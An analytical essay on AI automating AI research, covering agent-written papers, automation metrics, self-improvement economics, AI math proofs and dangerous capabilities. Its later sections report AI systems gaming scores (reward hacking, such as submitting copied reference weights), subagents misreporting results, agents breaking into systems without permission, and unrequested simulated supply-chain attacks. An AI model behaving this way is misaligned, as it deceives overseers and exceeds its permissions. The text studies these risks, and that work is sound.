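Ordinary peer review would have been a poor test. When NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

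Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. One, co-written by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about how language models' personas are structured and how far people can control them, which is close to alignment research. The other is about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from what such a model expects.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits, and web access. An agent could delegate work to subagents and get reviews of its drafts from several AI tools, including one that was given only the finished paper. The papers' authors had helped set the budgets.

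The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

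On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas got a 2 and the paper on tables got a 1. Both reviewers complained that the data and experiments were poorly justified, that little was new, and that the writing was very hard to follow. The second agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

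The agents' problems began after the first few hours. The researchers thought the agents' opening hypotheses were reasonable and much like their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent gave up six approaches within 14 hours and never fundamentally changed direction again. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

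The AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews to train better research agents. They also note that every paper in the experiment was poor, so the reviewer may have been judging quality or may simply reject everything.

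They repeated the question about tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, to check whether the failures were specific to one model or its software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways. Its experiments were too small to support its conclusions, and it made no new contribution.

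Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report that six days had not been enough, while the original authors had taken much longer and used far more GPU time. Some of the study's lead researchers are also, as they acknowledge, known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. These caveats are not enough to dismiss scores of 1 and 2, but they limit how far the result applies to other questions or to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

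The study still helps show which research skills agents lack. Its agents had sensible first ideas but poor judgement about what to do when those ideas ran into trouble, which suggests that "research taste", often treated as one ability, is more than one. Leike wanted to automate this kind of judgement when he listed choosing experiments and deciding what to do after finishing a paper. The study also supports his expectation that the engineering would come without any special effort.

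Kirgis and colleagues also read the agents' logs and found no significant reward hacking. Five times a subagent invented or misreported a result, and each time the main agent caught it. The experts easily saw that the papers were weak. This is mildly reassuring about the checking claim, but a bad paper is much easier to reject than one that is persuasive but wrong.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

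Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged. The figure is the share of lines going into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

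A typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Redwood Research had guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would become less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of very low-value code. People also have to review what the agents write, and Anthropic reports that this review has become a new bottleneck.

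In September, Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. It rates research and development tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At level 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

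Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the work Anthropic measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached level 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

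Even if the ratings are right, 26% is a share of the work, not a measure of how much faster it gets done. The word "leads" can also give the wrong impression, because at level 4 a person still writes the instruction and so chooses the problem. By this definition, an agent could lead every experiment in a project without any say in the project's purpose.

Anthropic has two measurements that come closer to measuring judgement. One is Claude Code's success rate on "open-ended" tasks, in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. It reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude model. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours. The problem was hard, but anyone could tell it was solved when the crashes stopped, whereas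 researchers have no such signal for an unpublished paper.

The other measurement tests how well models choose the next step. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions at which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, about five months later, did so 64% of the time.

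The rise from 51% to 64% is progress on a skill that Kirgis and colleagues found missing, but it applies only to detours, where the researcher was already going wrong. On 127 other decisions, where the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were a detour, a model that always overruled the researcher would improve on 64% of the detours and 20% of the rest, or about 24% of all decisions.

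OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern also depends on its definition of one, which is a system that people direct and that completes clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take an experienced person a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day. But high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

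The same data show that, over six months, the agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out probably removed many tasks without clear criteria for success, so the success rates mostly describe work that somebody can check.

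### How much faster the research goes

To measure a speed-up, you need to know how long the work would have taken without AI, which people usually don't. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the four years don't count as time saved.

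Claims about how much AI helped build a new model are also hard to check. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this contribution in the 81-page system card, the document in which the company describes the model's abilities and risks.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

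METR's best-known work on this is a 2025 trial in which AI reduced the productivity of experienced open-source developers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that the benefit was not clearly above zero in early 2025. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers used tools from before agents could work for hours on their own. In a survey METR published in May 2026, technical workers estimated their own gains at between 1.4 and 2 times. The two results do not show a trend, because the trial measured productivity and the survey asked people to estimate it.

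METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, also criticises Anthropic's use of staff surveys, citing METR's own findings on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives an explicitly low-confidence guess that Mythos Preview sped up the staff's work by about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

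By August, Anthropic's own estimate was much closer to that guess than to its staff's answers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in that month's Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed.

Each person can see a fourfold gain while the whole company sees less than a twofold gain, because researchers also wait for chips, for experiments to finish and for colleagues to review results, and faster programming shortens none of these waits. If AI makes half of a project four times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the project takes 62.5% of the original time, which makes it only 1.6 times as fast overall.

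### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

Even a modest gain could matter a great deal if each generation of AI made the next one arrive sooner. Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, work out how large the gain would have to be. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster even when outside inputs, such as staff and training compute, stop growing. In a simple version of their model, this happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

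return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

1. **Return to research** compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. An algorithm is more efficient if it reaches the same ability with less training compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1.
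2. **Gain in research effort** is how much more research a company gets done, in effect, when its model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is the quantity they know least about.
3. **Gain in capability** is how far better algorithms raise the index. When efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7, the index rises by about 6.5 points.

The second quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index would have to make a company's research at least about 15% more productive.

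To see how close the companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold gain from Anthropic's poll at face value. They assume AI gave no benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, so a fourfold gain means growth of about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 would mean less than 3% per point. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research about nine times as productive over those 16 points.

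The calculation is rough because the poll asked about Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, and the first quantity rests on estimates from before agents became widespread. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the gain per point is probably rising, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But a fourfold gain on the tasks people do would increase total research less than fourfold, because people's labour is only one input.

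Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. This distinction matters more for MIRI's argument than the threshold does, because only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to keep going. AI could therefore become extremely good at finding more efficient algorithms, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, while remaining mediocre at work that is harder to verify. Cunningham and colleagues do not apply this to alignment. But if alignment depends more on the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking, capabilities could accelerate without alignment keeping pace. Cunningham and colleagues add that narrow progress might spill over into broad progress, for instance if AI discovered a much better way for models to learn from few examples.

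### Alignment research compared with capability research

The plan needs alignment research to finish before the system that depends on it arrives. Suppose that, at the pace people work without AI, researchers need six more years to learn how to align a certain dangerous system and three more years to build it. AI then speeds up both kinds of research. Alignment is ready in time only if

alignment speed-up / capability speed-up ≥ years of alignment work / years of capability work

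Here the right-hand side is 6/3, so alignment research has to speed up at least twice as much as capability research. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the system arrives in under four months and the method for aligning it in just over seven, which is still too late. Governments and outside reviewers also lose most of the three years they would have had. Doubling only the speed of alignment research would have been enough. A company can therefore report a large total speed-up without making the plan any more likely to work.

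The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many years of either kind of work remain. MIRI would put the alignment figure far higher than six. The calculation also assumes that capability research continues, but MIRI wants it halted.

None of the figures on code, automation or staff output compares the two kinds of research. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation together, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. One measurement from Anthropic is relevant to the comparison. According to Raj, in a sample week in July 2026, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for all AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for research and development driven by AI.

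If the second category is part of the first, the share of compute going to AI-driven projects was about twice as high for safety work as for other research. That would suggest that Anthropic's safety researchers rely on agents at least as much as their colleagues do. But this is a share of compute in a single week, and it does not measure how much faster anyone worked. It is also unclear how much of the safety compute went to research. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the same 6% to 12% as going to safety monitoring. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time in August and monitored all their actions, which takes compute but produces no new alignment methods.

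Capability research will probably gain more from AI than alignment research, because it has many quick and reliable scores, such as the speed of a training run or the result on a benchmark. Alignment research has benchmarks for known failures, and agents have done well on them, but it must also address failures nobody has measured. If agents could do 80% of capability research and 50% of alignment research, and did their share ten times as fast as people, capability research would become 3.6 times as fast and alignment research 1.8 times as fast. With agents a hundred times as fast as people, the figures would be 4.8 and 2.0. Faster agents widen the gap because the work left to people slows alignment research more.

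The opposing argument is that capability research needs a great deal of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If chips are the bottleneck, additional AI researchers will mostly wait for them. Anthropic points out that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a frontier model. Extra labour would then help safety research more than capability research, provided the agents were good enough at safety research.

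Leike instead argued that an equal boost helps alignment more because fewer people work on it. Whether this is true depends on whether "equal" means the same number of agents or the same proportion. Suppose a company has 1,000 capability researchers and 100 alignment researchers, and each agent does the work of one person. If the company gives each group 1,000 agents, capability research has twice as many workers and alignment research has 11 times as many. If it gives each group agents in proportion to its size, both grow by the same factor. A company that doesn't make a deliberate choice would probably do the second, so Leike's argument is about how companies allocate their agents.

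The imbalance could also become dangerous well before AI does all the research. METR criticises Anthropic's February risk report for missing the possibility that AI greatly accelerates research and development before fully automating it. People would still set the direction during that period, but they would have less time to find out whether their alignment methods work.

A randomised trial could measure the ratio directly. Cunningham and colleagues call for trials that measure how much a more capable model raises people's productivity. A company could give a newer model to some of its alignment researchers and some of its capability researchers, give the rest an older one, and have experts grade the results without knowing which model each researcher used. Alignment research would be harder to grade, for the same reason that such work is hard for agents.

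Outsiders cannot run this trial because they lack access to the staff and unreleased models. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, information about the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Anthropic intends to keep publishing its measurements and to let outside evaluators monitor key ones. Rating safety and capability work separately on its automation scale would be an easy first step, though it would measure how much of each kind of work AI does, not how much AI speeds it up.

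## Whether useful research ability came before dangerous ability

The danger claim implies that AI will be dangerous by the time it is good enough to solve alignment. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo could only guess whether the useful or the dangerous abilities would come first. Since then, AI systems have proved famous theorems, and companies and governments have tested how well such systems hack, persuade and help with weapons.

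### What Yudkowsky granted in 2021

Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out AIs that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little. He imagined aliens offering an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory. People might then survive, he said, by building a shallow system that had memorised a vast number of simple proof patterns and searched very widely among them. Later that month, he wrote that he could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ended. He put designing nanomachinery in a different class, and thought it was no coincidence that nanomachinery could support a pivotal act while the proof could not.

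He argued that theorem proving revealed little about alignment research. A computer can check a proof, but people have to judge a scientific result. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and design experiments to tell them apart. Designing an experiment is a form of planning, because it means searching for an action with the right consequences.

They also discussed how intelligent a system could be before it became dangerous to question. Yudkowsky thought an AGI at the level of a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world if it had reached that level by training only on subjects like mathematics. He was more worried about the "Einstein" level. Ngo replied that evolution had hardly optimised human brains for science, so an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed,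 but said Ngo would overestimate the difference in difficulty until he understood what the two abilities had in common.

Yudkowsky also suspected that "Stack More Layers", meaning just enlarging models like GPT-3, would not lead to a GPT-6 that was a true AGI. OpenAI has since released a GPT-6, which Brockman personally believes is AGI. This does not clearly prove Yudkowsky wrong, because companies have also added a great deal of reinforcement learning on hard tasks. That may be the kind of thing he thought was missing, though he declined to say publicly what it was.

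### The mathematics results

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems whose answers a computer can check. The best model solved about 5% of them when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

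Those problems had known answers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that on 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on problems that were still open. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of results and come from a model OpenAI has not released. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each group answers one problem, the published results answer a little over 9% of the problems.

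Much of this work is still unverified. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts with spotting the error. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some of the writing is also very poor, and a mathematician who read the paper on one of his favourite problems said he would have binned it as a journal editor, according to Information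 Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model had some of the skill at choosing problems that Leike wanted to automate.

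One of the October manuscripts was a step towards the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis says that, apart from some trivial exceptions, every point where a certain function closely connected to the prime numbers equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model produced a purported proof that none of these points has a real part above 7/8. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had worked through the argument by 19 October.

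On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, volunteers who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers accepted it. On 22 November, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). Others have since cut the code to 300,000 lines or fewer, and leading mathematicians are beginning to understand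 the argument, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*.

Alpöge had an important part in the work. In his announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he set the general direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he also admits he has not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

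Almost nobody expected the proof so soon. A week earlier, forecasters had predicted it for around 2035, and 35 days before the announcement the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested it might come in 2050. Experts can evidently be wrong by decades about when an AI will gain an ability, so their predictions about which abilities will come later also deserve little confidence.

### Hacking, weapons and persuasion

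In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cyber capability, as a precaution, according to the model's system card. About seven months later, on 1 September, it named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI restricts Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's protective cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they depend on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra may be better at such attacks, more willing to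 attempt them, or both, but the completion rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

The clearest claim by a developer that the most dangerous ability has not arrived concerns biological and chemical weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the help it acknowledged is already serious.

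Yudkowsky also worried about AI that models people in detail, and the closest thing to this that has been measured is persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., preprint, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An AI could do this with many good arguments and endless patience, without modeling any one person in detail. But an AI that can persuade strangers to donate might also persuade an overseer to approve its work, whether or not it models the overseer in detail.

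### The order of events

Comparing dates gives a rough answer about whether useful research ability came before dangerous ability. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a language model first resolved a fairly famous problem exactly six months before Alpöge's announcement.

| Month in 2026 | Research ability | Dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
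| February | | OpenAI treats a model as High in cyber |
| May | An OpenAI model resolves the Erdős unit distance conjecture | |
| June | | AI out-persuades experts; Anthropic says Mythos 5 could help well-resourced attackers |
| July | Experts reject agents' papers on two open-ended research questions | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| September | Astra nearly completes FrontierMath Tier 4; OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI designates Astra Critical in cyber |
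| October | OpenAI publishes 722 manuscripts | |
| November | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann Hypothesis | |

AI systems improved at mathematics and hacking together, and both abilities came before the ability to do good open-ended research. This order is closer to what the danger claim predicts than to what its critics hoped for.

The dates are imperfect evidence because they record when somebody tested or announced an ability, not when a model first had it. The levels are also hard to compare, because "Critical" is a threshold OpenAI set for its own purposes, and a model above it is still far from able to overpower humanity. The two columns also often cover different systems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof is "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", whereas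 the published cyber results are for Astra. A model can appear in both columns only if its developer publishes both kinds of result.

### The argument that a usable interval exists

In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) argues that AIs became capable of superhuman research before they had broad autonomy in the real world, and that this order was lucky. He describes Claude as a superhuman mathematician that its users can leave unsupervised for weeks. He sees the Riemann proof as evidence that "the window exists" for automating safety research, because an AI with the insight and persistence to finish that proof might be able to do the same for interpretability.

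Ngo had already made a more general version of this argument. He accepted that a highly intelligent agent with unsuitable goals would be dangerous whatever its task, but asked how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would have to be. He listed tasks ranging from winning at chess, to proving the Riemann Hypothesis and curing cancer, to solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. He guessed that an AI could prove the hypothesis without becoming a dangerous agent, and asked what made the later tasks different. The proof fits his guess. A commenter in the same discussion suggested that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world, and mathematics is about as isolated as a hard task can be.

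The critics' strongest point is that Claude now writes most of the code that Anthropic merges, despite Yudkowsky's warning against having an AI write AI code, and no disaster has followed. This does not refute him, because he was talking about a system able to solve alignment, which would presumably write quite different code. It does show that less capable AI can do years of useful work in the domain he warned about, as Ngo thought it might.

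Snider's claim about trustworthiness is weaker. One reader asked him how research that runs for weeks differs from real-world autonomy, apart from the lack of a robot body. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July, and Claude models entered three organisations' systems without permission. Snider expects that the security measures companies added afterwards would have stopped Claude from hacking a university to look for a proof. If so, Claude's good behaviour is partly due to those measures rather than to its character. He also infers good behaviour partly from the absence of bad news, which is weak evidence about months of private work.

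Critics also should not treat the proof as evidence that a prediction of doom failed. In an old thought experiment, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computers, killing everyone. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says the idea may come from Marvin Minsky. The story illustrates how a harmless goal could lead a vastly powerful system to do harm. It does not imply that the first system able to find a proof would be that powerful, and Yudkowsky's 2021 comment shows that he did not think it would be.

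### The argument that danger came too

The proof alarmed Yudkowsky. He called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a coal-mine canary for dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI itself. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement of a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a production line that may soon reach it.

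This is consistent with what he said in 2021. A canary warns before the danger arrives, and he had always accepted that the world might survive past a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. He was less accurate about the prover, which he imagined as a shallow specialist that had learned mathematics through self-play. He was reassured about a village-idiot-level AGI only if it had been trained only on subjects like mathematics. Claude is a general system that people also use to write software and that has broken into real computers. This weakens the hope of a safe specialist and supports his view that abilities come bundled together.

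Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, goes further in a post reported in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*. He argues that AI research demands less intellect than the Riemann proof did. He concludes that models will be able to automate AI research, along with much of biology and weapons research, and that people could hardly control unconstrained self-improvement. In his view, the remaining obstacles are domain-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, rather than intelligence.

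Wang treats experimentation as a detail, but Yudkowsky said it was one of the things that separated science from theorem proving. The evidence so far supports Yudkowsky. The agents whose papers the experts rejected in July failed at judging experiments, even though they ran on models with considerable mathematical ability. Results in physics are also mixed. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Present systems are therefore hard to place on Yudkowsky's scale from village idiot to Einstein, because they are near the top for proofs and much lower for deciding what to do when an experiment fails.

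Random Developer, a commenter on Snider's post, gives MIRI's second reply, which is that nobody has yet done the research that matters. The commenter writes that the proof is excellent news if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann Hypothesis. But if robust alignment is much harder, or impossible, the same AI would be a superb assistant for building more powerful AI and still be nowhere near aligning it. Yudkowsky distinguished proofs from alignment five years before the Riemann proof, which counts against the suspicion critics may have that MIRI's side moves the goalposts with each new achievement. The distinction also limits what MIRI can claim. If proving theorems has little in common with alignment research, the danger from a superhuman mathematician is weak evidence about whether alignment research must be dangerous.

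OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까* summarises an Axios report of 24 November in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic called unreleased models too risky to release. One anonymous researcher feared that models much smarter than their makers could deceive those makers, and that many current safeguards would then stop working. These statements are second-hand, anonymous and include no measurements, but the staff have seen models that outsiders have not.

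### Observations that would separate the two readings

Both sides can explain the events of 2026, so more announcements of the same kind will settle little. A controlled experiment would directly test whether training a model to do alignment research also gives it dangerous skills. A developer could take an existing model, train one copy further on mathematics alone and another on alignment research tasks alone, and measure hacking and persuasion skills in both before and after. If those skills hardly changed in either copy, abilities would be more separable than Yudkowsky thinks. If they rose only in the copy trained on alignment research, he would be right that dangerous skills come with the ability to do such research, and that theorem proving differs from science in this respect.

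A second test is to repeat the July evaluation with the strongest available models, using unpublished questions from alignment research, and to publish the same models' results on dangerous tasks. If experts accepted the resulting papers, MIRI could no longer reply that no AI does relevant research. The result would count against the danger claim only if those models were also poor at causing harm, which looks unlikely for any successor to Astra. Otherwise, critics would have to argue that people can safely use a system with dangerous skills because it is not inclined to misuse them or because its operators can contain it. This defence differs from the one Ngo offered in 2021 and depends on how models behave during long research tasks.

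The length of the interval also matters. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he mostly expected less than five years between AGI at a roughly human level and AGI that destroys the world if someone turns it up. If Brockman is right that the first stage began in September 2026, the five years end in September 2031. Survival past that date would count against Yudkowsky's expectation if companies had kept scaling up their models, but much less so if they had stopped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for an industry-wide cap on AI development, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. A cap would undermine this test but give researchers more time to use whatever safe systems they have.

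## Cheating by AI agents during research tasks

How AI agents behave during research matters more if the useful ones also have dangerous skills. Their best-documented misbehaviour is reward hacking, which means raising a score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Anthropic's automated researchers did this in both of the company's studies, and agents from other developers have done it while writing code, training models and taking security tests.

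### Why training on a score leads to cheating

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat the choices it made in high-scoring attempts. The score only approximates what the developers want. For example, they may want working software but score it by whether it passes a set of tests. Software written only to pass those tests then gets the same score as software that works, and training reinforces both equally.

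A simple calculation shows when cheating earns more. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a cheating attempt passes the tests with probability *q*. Suppose also that the developers detect a fraction *d* of the successful cheats and score them as zero. Cheating has the higher average score whenever

q × (1 − d) > p

Suppose a cheat always passes unless developers detect it (*q* = 1). On an easy task, where honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, cheating scores worse than honest work if developers detect more than 5% of it. On a hard task, where honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, that threshold rises to 95%. On an impossible task, cheating scores better unless developers detect every case. The model doesn't need to calculate this, because training favours whatever scored well. Training also favours the cheats that developers miss, since only those score anything.

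Models trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning exploit flawed tasks substantially more often than models without that training. Bowkis and colleagues also observe that cheating and similar behaviour seem to get worse as tasks get harder. Models can cheat even when a task is possible. *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them* reports that frontier models also exploited the scoring software when they had to speed up code in hard but realistic problems.

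Reward hacking, unlike scheming, does not require a hidden objective. An agent that cheats on a test is still pursuing its assigned goal of a high score, even if it conceals how it got that score. A scheming agent might do a task honestly because behaving well now helps it achieve a different aim later. Under Bowkis and colleagues' definition of scheming, an agent can reward hack in isolated cases without being a schemer.

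Evidence of reward hacking is enough to support MIRI's checking claim, which does not depend on scheming. The most worrying version of the transfer claim, in which a system behaves well until it has a real chance to take over, requires evidence of something much closer to scheming.

### The models of 2025

METR reported in June 2025 that frontier models were cheating on its research-engineering tasks. On one task, the cheating rate was almost 100%, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. The agent had to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, while leaving the resulting weights (the model's learned numbers) almost unchanged. The scoring script measured the running time and compared the weights with a reference copy, so an agent could skip the training and hand in a copy of the reference weights.

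That was the easiest task to cheat on, so the figure is weak evidence about research tasks in general. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a separate test, compared five models in four scenarios, one adapted from METR's work. OpenAI's o3 cheated by far the most, often even when its instructions forbade it. Claude Opus 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7, so newer models were not always worse. The ranking is rough because it relied on one language model with a single prompt to judge cheating. All five models are now well behind the frontier, and the results are useful mainly as a baseline for later findings.

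### Agents that train other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on post-training, the stage of development that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent got a small base model, one benchmark on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours on one GPU. Four base models and seven benchmarks gave 28 combinations. The agents could use any method and any data except the benchmark's test questions, but they could not change the scoring code or submit a different model. A language model checked each agent's code and data for cheating, and any run it flagged received the untrained model's score.

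Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had officially trained. The agents sometimes beat the developers on a narrow goal. One raised a small Google model's score to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scored 67%.

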